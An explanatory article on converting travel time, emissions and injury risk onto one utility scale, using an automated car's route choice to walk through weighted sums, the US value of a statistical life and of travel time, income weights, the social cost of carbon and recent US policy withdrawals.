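# Putting travel time, emissions and injuries on one utility scale: money, wellbeing and the value judgements in the conversion

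## What it means to score different effects on one scale

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot, often has to choose between actions that differ in several ways. One route is quicker, another burns less fuel, and a third carries a lower risk of injury. Engineers often have the system convert every effect into points on a single scale, add up the points and choose the action with the best total. Governments do much the same, usually with money as the scale, when they decide whether a new road or safety rule is worth its cost.

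The theory behind the practice is called multi-attribute utility theory. Its standard textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, takes what they call a "prescriptive" approach. It aims to help people of normal intelligence think systematically about hard choices, rather than to describe how people actually choose or set an ideal for a superhuman reasoner.

### From an action to a total

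*Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) uses two models to evaluate possible actions. An impact model predicts what each action will lead to, with probabilities where the outcome is uncertain. A preference model then rates how good each predicted outcome is. Keeney complained that most environmental studies of the time had only the impact model and left officials to judge the outcomes in their heads.

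A list of attributes links the two models. An attribute is one kind of effect an option has, measured in its own unit, such as minutes, kilograms of CO2 or probability of death. For example, suppose a car with one passenger can take either of two roads, with illustrative figures for each.

| Attribute | Fast road | Slow road |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| CO2 | 3.0 kg | 2.5 kg |
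| Probability of a death | 3 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |

The fast road saves six minutes, but it emits half a kilogram more CO2 and raises the chance of a death by one in ten million. Poole and Mackworth (2023) set students a similar problem in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, in which a delivery robot can take a short route past some stairs or a longer route where an accident is less likely.

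To compare the roads the car needs a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome one number, higher for better outcomes. The simplest is the weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of the three attributes, and the w's are fixed weights. The weights are negative because nobody wants more of any of the three. Suppose they are −1 per minute, −2 per kilogram and −40 million for a certain death, so that each one-in-ten-million chance of death lowers the score by 4 points. The fast road scores −24 − 6 − 12 = −42 and the slow road −30 − 5 − 8 = −43, so the car takes the fast road. If the weight on a death were −60 million and the other weights stayed the same, the totals would be −48 and −47, and the car would take the slow road.

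Doubling all three weights would double both totals and leave the choice unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio is an exchange rate that gives the amount of one attribute worth one unit of another. In the first set of weights, w₂/w₁ = 2, so avoiding a kilogram of CO2 is worth two minutes of travel. The ratio w₃/w₁ is 40 million, so preventing one expected death (one death on average, over a great many trips) is worth 40 million minutes of travel. The choice changes at 50 million minutes, or about 95 years.

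Outcomes are rarely certain, so the car must also account for probability. The sum already includes the risk of death as a small probability times a large weight. Suppose the fast road also has a one-in-four chance of a jam, which adds eight minutes and changes nothing else. With the original weights, the fast road scores −42 without a jam and −50 with one. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of −44, so the slow road, at −43, is now the better choice.

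Each possible outcome has to be scored before the scores are averaged. Keeney compares two policies, one that is certain to kill half the fish in a stream and one that has an even chance of killing all of them or none. The expected number of dead fish is the same, but he writes that most people would prefer the sure loss of half. A utility function can represent that preference, which a fixed weight per fish cannot, if losing the second half of the stock lowers the score more than losing the first.

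### Weights that nobody wrote down

Leaving the weights unstated does little to avoid this. When the options conflict, a planner that picks one acts as if it had made a trade-off, whatever its code contains. If a kilogram of CO2 counts for two minutes and the car takes the fast road, its behaviour fits an exchange rate below 50 million minutes per death. If it takes the slow road, its behaviour fits a rate above that, or a rule that no number of minutes can outweigh a death. One choice gives only a bound, but a long run of choices narrows the range, unless they are so inconsistent that no set of weights fits them.

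Economists have applied this reasoning to governments. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) estimated that in the states that did so, speeds rose by about 2.5 miles per hour and fatality rates by roughly 35 percent, saving about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third of that. On this argument, states that adopted the higher limit must have valued the hours more than the lives, so the figure is an upper bound on what they would have given up to prevent a death.

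The inference depends on the assumption that legislators foresaw the deaths, and the economists chose to price an hour at the wage. The figure also applies to a statistical life, meaning an unspecified death among many people exposed to a small risk. According to Princeton University's account of the research, the value can be infinite for the family of a particular victim. Still, the exchange rate implied by those states is 125,000 hours, or 7.5 million minutes, per death. That is far below the 50 million minutes at which the car changes roads, so a planner using this rate would take the fast road.

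If a decision uses some exchange rate anyway, there is a case for writing it down. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents argues that when utilities are explicit, people can dispute them and analysts can vary them to see how much the decision depends on them. Its example is government spending on making schools safe in earthquakes. Many officials are reluctant to trade money against children's lives openly, and the textbook says that when they avoid doing so, they tend to undervalue the lives. It gives no data for that claim, and one can imagine the opposite error, where a vivid danger gets far more money than a less vivid one that kills more people. In either case, people can correct the weights only if they can see them.

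### When one number can represent a ranking

A weighted sum always produces a ranking, but there may be no set of numbers that reproduces a ranking people actually hold. The usual conditions for such numbers to exist are that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.

Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, the person regards one as at least as good as the other. This is easier to accept when the outcomes are alike than when they differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone may have no view about which is better, and some philosophers hold that certain goods are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure by which to compare their amounts. Poole and Mackworth argue that agents have to act and so must have preferences.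 That is reasonable as an account of a machine's behaviour, since the machine will take one road or the other, but it doesn't show that the people who built the machine, or who live beside the road, had a preference for it to copy.

Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on looks can easily break this rule by judging A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The standard objection to such a cycle is that the buyer would pay a little for each swap and end up with her original car and less money. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to let us assign numbers that rank the options from worst to best.

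However, numbers that record only the order of outcomes are no use for averaging. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble has an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another has an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. Rescoring the best outcome as 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

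The theory uses choices between gambles to fix the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Take arriving early as the best outcome, a fatal crash as the worst, and arriving late as something in between. Continuity requires some probability of a crash, perhaps a minute one, at which a gamble between arriving early and crashing is exactly as good as arriving late for certain. The probability of arriving early in that gamble is then the utility of arriving late, on a scale from 0 to 1. People accept such gambles whenever they drive faster to save time. A person who would refuse every one of them gives safety lexical priority over time, which no finite weight on a death can represent. Expected utility also needs a few other conditions, chiefly that replacing one outcome in a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble as good as before.

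All of this concerns one person's ranking. Two people can rank every outcome and every gamble identically even if one cares little about nearly all of them and the other finds the same outcomes wonderful or unbearable, so their choices don't reveal the difference. A system that weighs a passenger's travel time against a pedestrian's risk, or against climate damage to people not yet born, therefore needs a further assumption about how to compare different people's gains and losses, which the theory of individual choice cannot provide.

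### When the effects can simply be added

Adding requires more than the existence of a number. How much one attribute matters must not depend on the level of the others.

Suppose a ten-minute delay lowers the score by 10 points on an ordinary trip. If the passenger is bleeding badly and the car is heading for a hospital, the same delay might reasonably lower it by 1,000 points. No single value of w₁ gives both results, so a planner with a fixed weight on time will either drive too slowly for the injured passenger or hurry too much on ordinary trips. *Preferences and Utility*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls the assumption that attributes do not interact "often not a good assumption" and gives the example of a flight and a hotel room for the same day, each worth little without the other.

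Bouyssou and Pirlot report in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that many decision analysts blame such failures of the sum on a poor choice of attributes. In the hospital case, one could count ordinary minutes separately from minutes before an injured person reaches a doctor, and give each its own weight. One could also add a term for the combination of delay and injury, but the number of weights can then grow very quickly. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible terms, although most may be zero. Keeney proved that under somewhat weaker conditions the utility function must be either a sum or a particular kind of product, in which one extra constant determines how the attributes interact. He thought these two forms were the practical ones for four or more attributes, and often a good approximation even where the conditions do not quite hold. The approximation seems right for two roads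 that differ by six minutes, but much less so for an emergency.

A weighted sum with fixed weights also assumes that each unit counts for as much as the one before. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe an imaginary consultant choosing an office. He would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70 to 78 percent. Starting from 78 percent, he would want a rise of ten percentage points for the same five minutes. A sum may still represent his preferences, but only if a separate curve first converts each attribute into a value. The exchange rate between attributes then depends on where he starts.

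### What counts, in what unit, and at what rate

Someone who objects to putting a price on a life may think the analysis leaves out the people most at risk, dislike money as the unit, or accept money but find the sum too small. It helps to separate the questions of which effects to count, which unit to use, and what exchange rate to apply.

A study of automated vehicles shows how much can depend on the unit and the exchange rates. In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) asked 19 experts, most of whom also co-wrote the paper, to judge four futures: no automated vehicles, unregulated ones, regulated ones that private owners or companies could buy, and regulated ones in commercial fleets only. The unit was severity as the experts judged it, first on a scale from 0 to 3 and then on one from 1 to 10. The exchange rates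 came from points each expert gave for importance, which the researchers rescaled to a total of 100. The regulated fleet had the best weighted sum.

Much of the result depended on choices made before anyone set a weight. Dubljevic and colleagues listed 13 harms and eight benefits, and some effects appear on both sides. Time spent in traffic jams is a harm, for instance, and reducing traffic jams is the example given for an environmental benefit. Counting an effect twice gives it more weight than anyone chose. The researchers also treated the present transport system as the baseline and did not score its benefits, so it has none in the final comparison. They admit that their way of weighting harms against benefits is open to question.

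Several kinds of scale are common in practice. A money scale measures effects by what people would pay for a gain or accept as compensation for a loss, and it can cover travel time, emissions and risks. A health scale counts years of life, adjusted for how healthy they are. The six minutes in the car example don't count on this scale unless the delay makes somebody ill, so the slow road scores better whatever value is placed on a life, because it is better on both emissions and injuries. A wellbeing scale uses people's own ratings of how their lives are going, so a delay counts to the extent that it lowers those ratings.

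For the last kind, researchers present people with pairs of options, or observe what they choose, and calculate the weights that best fit those choices. The weights need no outside unit, because their ratios are enough to rank the options. This kind overlaps with the use of money as a scale, because an analyst can express the weights in dollars once one attribute has a price. Ashenfelter and Greenstone did this with a choice of speed limit and an hourly wage.

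## Money: how the US transport department prices an hour and a life

The US Department of Transportation publishes a dollar price for an hour of travel and another for preventing a death. Its analysts use both to evaluate proposed regulations, according to the department's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. States and cities also use them when they apply for federal road and rail grants. The *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) allows applicants to replace many national figures with local data, but the department asks them to keep the national prices for deaths, injuries and travel time.

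An engineer could use the two prices to set the exchange rate between time and risk in a car's utility function. But the prices rest on quite different evidence, and the department had to make several choices to turn that evidence into a single figure for each.

### The price of a death

The US Department of Transportation prices a death using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people would pay to remove a small risk of dying, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for their life. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, and that each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death, so the VSL is $14.2 million. That is the current figure, in 2025 dollars, in the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it last updated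 in March 2026.

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life more simply, by the earnings the victim would have brought in. By that measure, a pensioner's death costs almost nothing. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the usual objection, that people do not value their family and friends mainly for their earning capacity. Economists began using what people would pay for safety instead.

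Most of the department's evidence comes from wages. If one job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more than an otherwise identical job, workers who are only just willing to take it accept $1,000 for that extra risk. This implies a VSL of $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and other ways, so researchers use statistical models to isolate the part of the wage that compensates for danger. Some studies follow people who change jobs, so that both wages reflect the same person's preferences.

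The method assumes that workers know the risks they run. If they underestimate them, they will ask for too little extra pay, and the VSL will come out too low. Purchases of safety equipment are also an imperfect guide, because a cyclist who pays $50 for a helmet might have paid twice that for the protection, or might have bought it partly for its looks. Surveys can state a risk exactly, but the amounts people say they would pay often don't rise in proportion to it. If they offer $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and only $600 to remove twice that risk, the first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second implies $3 million.

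In 2013 the department followed the advice of five economists and used only wage studies from the previous ten years that drew on a full federal census of deaths at work. It found 15 such studies and kept nine. Their estimates of the value of a life ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, with an average of $9.1 million. The six it dropped included two with estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, which it considered implausibly high. It may well have been right, since one of these estimates came from a researcher who acknowledged that his figures were very high. Including the two would have raised the average to $12.7 million.

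Since then the department has adjusted the average each year for growth in prices and incomes:

VSL now = VSL then × (prices now ÷ prices then) × (real income now ÷ real income then)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1 percent. Before 2013 the department used 0.55. Newer studies suggested values between about 1.3 and 1.6, but the department chose 1.0 because the research seemed unsettled. From 2012 to 2015 prices rose by 3.23 percent and real weekly earnings by 1.79 percent, which raised the VSL from $9.1 million to $9.6 million. Today's $14.2 million is the average from the same nine studies, adjusted for further changes in prices and real incomes.

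### The price of an hour

Researchers price an hour from what people pay to save time. Where a toll road runs beside a free one, a driver who pays $4 to arrive 15 minutes sooner values her time at $16 an hour or more. More often, researchers use questionnaires that ask people to choose between imaginary trips with different times and costs. Questionnaires cover many more alternatives, but they rely on people to predict their own behaviour.

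White (2016), in *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, reduced this research to fixed fractions of income. An hour of local personal travel, including commuting, is valued at half of median hourly household income. Median household income was $56,516 in 2015, or $27.20 an hour over a working year of 2,080 hours, so the value was $13.60. An hour of business travel is valued at the full cost of employing someone, $25.40 in the same year, because the employer loses an hour of paid work. The personal rate is lower partly because most employees cannot turn a saved hour into extra pay.

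The choice of one half is a judgement, and other countries have made different ones. White converted European values for car commuters into 2008 dollars, and they ranged from $6.77 an hour in Sweden to $18.52 in Spain. The guidance gives 35 to 60 percent of income as a plausible range for local personal trips. White concedes that the choice is partly arbitrary, because neither the research nor the expert panels agree closely enough to settle it.

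Every minute saved has the same price, however short the saving, though some critics of adding up small gains reject this assumption. White defends it on the practical grounds that any large saving consists of many small ones, and nobody knows how short a saving must be before it stops mattering. Everyone in the vehicle counts separately, so a sleeping child adds as much as the driver. The scheme fits some travellers poorly. A few would pay to spend longer on a scenic road, and a passenger who can work on a laptop gains little from arriving sooner. The same may prove true of many passengers in automated cars, but White's table has no separate rate for them.

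### The prices at work

Riesenberg's June 2026 training slides, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, apply the two prices to an imaginary railway crossing. The prices, in 2024 dollars, are $13.7 million per death and $21.80 per person-hour. The $50 million project would separate the road from the railway and improve two miles of track. Seven people died at the crossing in the past ten years, and the example assumes that the project would prevent all such deaths. Preventing 0.7 deaths a year at $13.7 million each is worth $9.59 million a year.

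Trains also hold up 1,000 cars a day for an average of two minutes. With the national average of 1.52 people in each car, the saving is:

2/60 hour × 1,000 cars × 1.52 people × $21.80 × 365 days = $403,155 a year

Preventing deaths therefore accounts for 96 percent of the yearly benefit. Over ten years of operation, discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefits come to $57.3 million and the costs to $40.8 million. Time savings alone would cover about 6 percent of the costs. Seven deaths is a small number to base a forecast on, and if four people had died instead, the same calculation would have put the costs above the benefits.

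At $13.7 million per statistical life and $21.80 per hour, the department values one such life the same as about 628,000 hours of travel, or roughly 72 years. This is equivalent to saving three minutes for each of 12.6 million people. The 628,000 hours are about five times the 125,000 hours per death that Ashenfelter and Greenstone found in the states that raised their speed limits.

An automated car can use the same prices to choose between two roads. In a second example, the faster road saves 3 minutes but adds a 1 in 10 million risk that a pedestrian dies, and 2 kg of CO2. The calculation leaves out the cost of fuel and, for now, the CO2, for which the department withdrew its recommended money values in 2025. Three minutes are worth $1.09 to each person in the car, and the added risk costs $13.7 million divided by 10 million, or $1.37.

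| People in the car | Value of time saved | Cost of added risk | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.09 | $1.37 | Slow |
| 1.52 (national average) | $1.66 | $1.37 | Fast |
| 2 | $2.18 | $1.37 | Fast |

The average of 1.52 people per car makes sense for a crossing that thousands of cars use, but a route planner in a single car can count the actual passengers. A planner that used the average would send people travelling alone down the fast road, where they save $1.09 of time and impose $1.37 of risk on someone else. A planner that counts passengers avoids this, but it exposes pedestrians to more danger when the car is fuller, because the time saved is worth more. If the car is empty, the fast road saves no one any time unless somebody is waiting for the car.

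At average occupancy, the fast road comes out ahead by only 29 cents, a small margin given the uncertainty in the prices. In 2016, when the VSL was $9.6 million, the department told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.4 million and $13.4 million. Scaling that range to a VSL of $13.7 million gives about $7.7 million to $19.1 million. At the low end, the risk costs 77 cents, and even a lone passenger should take the fast road. At the high end, it costs $1.91, and a car with 1.52 people should take the slow one. The slow road also comes out ahead if time is priced at 35 percent of income instead of 50, because the time of 1.52 people is then worth less than $1.20.

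### Whose income sets the price

Both prices are based on what people would pay, and richer people can pay more. One wage study that the department cites found that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises by 2.24 percent for each 1 percent of extra income among low earners, and by 1.23 percent among high earners. Suppose the car used each pedestrian's own VSL, and that VSL rose only in proportion to income, which is more cautious than the study's figures. A pedestrian with half the average income would have a VSL of $6.85 million, and the risk to her would cost 69 cents. The car would then take the fast road to save a lone passenger time worth $1.09, so it would drive more dangerously past poor people than past rich ones.

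The department applies a single national value of a statistical life, regardless of people's age or income, how they travel or the kind of risk they face. When a measure mainly affects infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, analysts must tell decision-makers but still use the same value. The department says it does this because its rules usually affect a broad cross-section of people, and for "other policy reasons" that it does not specify.

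The department does let the value of time vary with income. For personal trips between cities, it multiplies the hourly rate by 1.9 for travel by air or high-speed rail, because air travellers have higher incomes. In 2015, that made an hour worth $36.10 to an air passenger and $19.00 to someone on a long-distance bus, though the department puts the same value on preventing either person's death.

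A uniform price for safety can overstate what people would pay when they fund their own safety. If a poor town has to fund a safer crossing from local taxes, and its residents would pay only half the national price for the added safety, an analyst who uses the national price may recommend the crossing when residents would rather have a clinic or lower taxes.

This objection does not apply to the route example, because the passengers give up time to make the pedestrian safer, without her giving up anything.

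### Compensation that nobody pays

On the fast road, the passengers gain and the pedestrian loses. Economists often justify adding such gains and losses together with the compensation test, also called the Kaldor-Hicks test after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. With 1.52 people aboard, the passengers could pay $1.37 to the people at risk and keep 29 cents.

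Workers in the wage studies are paid extra for taking a dangerous job and can turn it down, but the pedestrian is neither paid for her risk nor asked to accept it. Defenders of the test answer that the same woman is a passenger on some days and a pedestrian on others, so a policy that passes the test on every trip should leave her better off over the years. That is plausible for most adults under a national road policy, but much less so for a child who walks to school beside a commuter route and never rides in the cars.

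The price also becomes unreliable when one person's risk is large. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to risk, someone who would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would pay $142,000 to remove a 1 in 100 risk, but few people have that much to spend. The US Department of Transportation warns analysts not to assume a constant value of a statistical life (VSL) for substantially larger risks, because willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion once it takes up much of a year's income.

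This problem can arise even when a project involves few deaths in total. Suppose the 0.7 expected deaths a year at the imaginary crossing are spread evenly across 1,400 regular users. Each user then faces a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year. A VSL of $13.7 million implies that each would pay $6,850 a year to remove that risk, which many could not afford.

The problem can arise within a single trip by an automated car. When the car chooses a road, the people who will be walking there are unidentified, and a risk of 1 in 10 million is tiny for any of them. Once its sensors detect a particular person stepping off the kerb, a manoeuvre might expose her to a risk of 1 in 100. Multiplying that risk by the VSL gives $137,000, but the wage studies provide no evidence that she would accept that sum for such a risk.

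### Weighting gains and losses by income

The compensation test counts a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Distributional weights drop that assumption by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a weight:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. A dollar counts the same for everyone if η is 0, and twice as much for someone with half the income if η is 1. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes η is 1.0 for discounting and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

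Suppose one passenger earns $100,000 and the pedestrian earns $25,000. Assume also that each person's willingness to pay is proportional to income and matches the department's prices at a reference income of $50,000.

| Method | Passenger's 3 minutes | Pedestrian's added risk | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each would pay, unweighted | $2.18 | $0.69 | Fast |
| Weighted with η = 1 (weights 0.5 and 2) | $1.09 | $1.37 | Slow |
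| Weighted with η = 1.5 (weights 0.35 and 2.83) | $0.77 | $1.94 | Slow |

With η at 1, the weighted amounts equal the department's uniform prices for a car with one passenger. The weight halves the amount the passenger would pay, which is twice the average, and doubles the amount the pedestrian would pay, which is half the average. Under these assumptions, a uniform price for lives and hours already has the effect of an income weight, so an analyst who also applied weights would correct for income twice. Uniform prices don't correct effects that are already in dollars, so a $5 toll counts as $5 whether a cleaner or a surgeon pays it.

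To weight gains and losses by income, the analyst must know the incomes of the people affected, which can be hard to trace. For example, a delivery company that pays a toll may pass it on to its customers. Some economists prefer to choose projects by the unweighted total and help poorer people through taxes and benefits. That may be more efficient if the government actually provides the help, but no tax system compensates a pedestrian for the risk from a particular car.

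US policy on weights changed twice in 15 months. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its main guidance on how federal agencies analyse regulations. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes how the revision let agencies use weights based on the value of an extra dollar at different incomes. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, was written by someone who worked on the first analysis using such weights to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024.

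The Trump administration withdrew the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 in February 2025 and, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, brought back the 2003 version. The withdrawal removed the weighting option that the revision had introduced. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the separate guidance for federal programmes.

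British guidance gives distribution a larger role. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, lists the distribution of costs and benefits among the factors in value for money. A payment from one person to another cancels out in the total, but officials must still show who gains and who loses. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the stronger encouragement to use weights where relevant, while London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* reports no major new guidance on distributional and spatial analysis. UK officials consider distribution alongside the benefit-cost ratio when they make a final judgement. No official makes that judgement when a car chooses a road, so the car's designers would have to build any concern for distribution into the score or into a separate rule.

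### Refusing to name a price

Economists argue that decisions like this imply a price on a life, as the speed limits did, even if people who object to these judgements would rather not set one. The department's guidance describes a "break-even" VSL, at which a measure's benefits equal its costs. For the imaginary crossing it is about $9.6 million, so if only deaths and delays matter, refusing to build the crossing implies a VSL below that.

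The reply is strongest where implicit prices vary. Suppose an agency spends $50 million to prevent one death at one crossing and rejects projects elsewhere that would prevent one death per $5 million. Moving the money would prevent ten deaths instead of one. An agency that never works out its cost per death prevented is unlikely to notice this.

However, the argument does not show that willingness to pay should set the price. A legislature could choose a figure on other grounds, and the department's decision to use one VSL for everybody is already partly such a choice. Refusing a risk also does not always mean putting a high price on it. A city might keep automated cars off the fast road because pedestrians have not agreed to the extra risk, yet allow passengers to accept an equal risk to themselves. A single VSL cannot represent that policy, because it gives the two risks the same cost.

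## Emissions: what happens when a price is set, disputed and withdrawn

The dollar comparison of the two roads left out the 2 kg of CO2 that the fast road adds, because the US Department of Transportation no longer recommends a dollar value for CO2. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets US pollution limits, also stopped pricing the harm from greenhouse gases, soot and smog in its rules.

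### From a tonne of CO2 to a sum of money

The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of all future damage from one more tonne of CO2. To calculate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, once with a projected path of emissions and once with an extra tonne in a single year. The extra tonne makes the second run very slightly warmer for centuries. The model converts that warming into damage, such as lower output, flooded property and deaths, and puts a money value on whatever has no market price. Finally it reduces each year's damage to its value today and adds up the years:

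SCC = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is the extra damage after one year, D₂ is the extra damage after two years, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which we reduce the value of future costs and benefits relative to present ones.

The estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide depends heavily on which kinds of damage the model includes. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, started from DICE-2016, a widely used model in which deaths make up less than 5 percent of the damage and a tonne emitted in 2020 costs $37. Adding deaths from changes in temperature, with the rest of the model unchanged, raised the cost to $258. That figure also depends on the value of a year of life, which Bressler set at four times the world's average yearly consumption per person. The cost is $135 if a year of life is valued at average consumption and $789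 if it is valued at 16 times that amount.

US governments have used very different figures for the damage from a tonne of emissions. The first Trump administration's estimates ran from $1 to $7, according to Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). For a tonne emitted in 2020, the Biden administration returned to $51 in 2021, and the EPA adopted a central value of $190 in December 2023. EPA staff acknowledged in a presentation that even the $190 figure left out many kinds of climate damage (EPA, 2024).

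National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) objects that the EPA's $190 is more than three times the $51, even though the EPA assumed less than a third of the future emissions. It also complains that the EPA never broke the increase down by cause. This second complaint is fair, because a reader who disputes one assumption needs to know how much of the $190 depends on it. The lower emissions do weaken another common criticism, that the social cost of carbon relies on worst-case scenarios.

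### Discounting damage a century away

One cause of the increase from $51 to $190 is that the discount rate fell from 3 percent to 2 percent. If a tonne of CO2 does $1,000 of damage 100 years from now, that damage is worth $1,000 ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰, or $52, today at 3 percent. At 2 percent it is worth $138. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the EPA's values for other rates, which also rise as the rate falls.

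| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | EPA's 2023 value for a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85 | $120 |
| 2% | $138 | $190 |
| 1.5% | $226 | $340 |

The transport department now tells grant applicants to discount all costs and benefits at 7 percent. At that rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $1.15 today, so even if the department restored a carbon price, one calculated at 7 percent would be very small.

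Economists usually build the rate from two parts:

r = δ + ηg

The first part, δ, is the rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less merely because they live later. The second part multiplies g, the growth of consumption per person, by η, the exponent from the income weights. With δ at 0.5 percent, η at 1 and growth of 1.5 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent. Most of this rate is an income weight applied across time, because people in 2126 are expected to be richer than people today. Someone who accepts that reasoning can still refuse to set δ above zero, since being born later is not obviously a reason to matter less. If climate change made some people poorer than we are, the income weight would make their losses count for more.

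The EPA relied largely on evidence from markets. *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, comments from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, supported the move to a 2 percent discount rate because market interest rates had fallen since the government calculated the 3 percent rate in 2003. The comments also backed the EPA's decision to let the rate vary with economic growth. Interest rates show how people trade their own money between one year and another, so they are weaker evidence of how much a passenger today is entitled to take from someone not yet born.

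### Whose damage counts

CO2 mixes through the atmosphere, so most of the damage from an American car falls outside the United States. Common Dreams' *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less* attributes the first Trump administration's figure of $7 partly to its decision to leave out damage in other countries. One argument for counting only domestic damage is that US residents pay for US rules and the government answers to them. But every country's emissions harm the others, and if each counts only the damage at home, all of them will emit more than they would under an agreement that made everyone better off.

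A global count still has to value deaths in countries with very different incomes. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group whose results Bressler used, calculated the cost of deaths alone at $38.10 a tonne by counting the years of life lost and valuing each year according to income in the region. When it gave every death the same value, based on a world average, the cost rose to $149. Much of the harm falls in poor countries, where the first method values each year of life less.

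Bressler uses the world average and notes that no national government values the lives of its richer citizens more highly in such calculations. The US transport department, for example, applies the same value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone. The drawback of the world average is that it is far below the American figure. Average consumption in his model is just under $12,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about $48,000 and 40 years come to less than $2 million.

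### From soot to money

Burning fuel also produces fine particles, called PM2.5 because they measure 2.5 micrometres or less across. Some come straight from exhausts and chimneys, and others form in the air from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind. Analysts estimate how a change in emissions alters particle levels in each county. They then combine that with the number of people exposed, their usual death rate and the added risk found in health studies to estimate the change in deaths.

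Suppose a million people breathe an extra microgram of PM2.5 per cubic metre for a year. If 8,000 of them would have died that year anyway and the pollution raises the death rate by 0.6 percent, it causes 48 more deaths. Valued at $13.7 million each, those deaths cost $658 million. Hospital visits and lost working days add to the total.

Most of this harm occurs within years, so the discount rate matters much less than it does for CO2. Location matters much more, because a gram of soot does more harm on a crowded street than on an empty moor, whereas a planner could use one price for a kilogram of CO2 anywhere in the world.

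### How the US withdrew its prices

The transport department removed its values for CO2 and other greenhouse gases from its grant guidance in May 2025. In slides from June 2026, Riesenberg attributes this to compliance with Executive Order 14154, "Unleashing American Energy", and a memorandum from the White House budget office. The slides offer no new estimate of the damage from these gases, and they still recommend money values for PM2.5, sulphur oxides and nitrogen oxides. In November 2025 the Federal Transit Administration, part of the department, also dropped the cost of carbon from its main grants for new transit lines. It had counted that cost since 2013, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carbon Costs Left Off Requirements for Federal Transit Grants* (2025).

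In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone, the main ingredient of smog. It announced the change in a few paragraphs of a rule on gas turbines (Mississippi Free Press), without the usual public comment (ABC News, 2026). The agency objected that dollar figures implied false precision because the underlying estimates were too uncertain. But it kept calculating what the rules cost industry. Hubbell and Krupnick call this an unbalanced assessment in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

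On 12 February 2026 the Trump administration announced the repeal of the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. In the same action the EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Hindustan Times' *How dangerous is Donald Trump's "endangerment" decision?* reports that the agency expected savings of more than $1.3 trillion.

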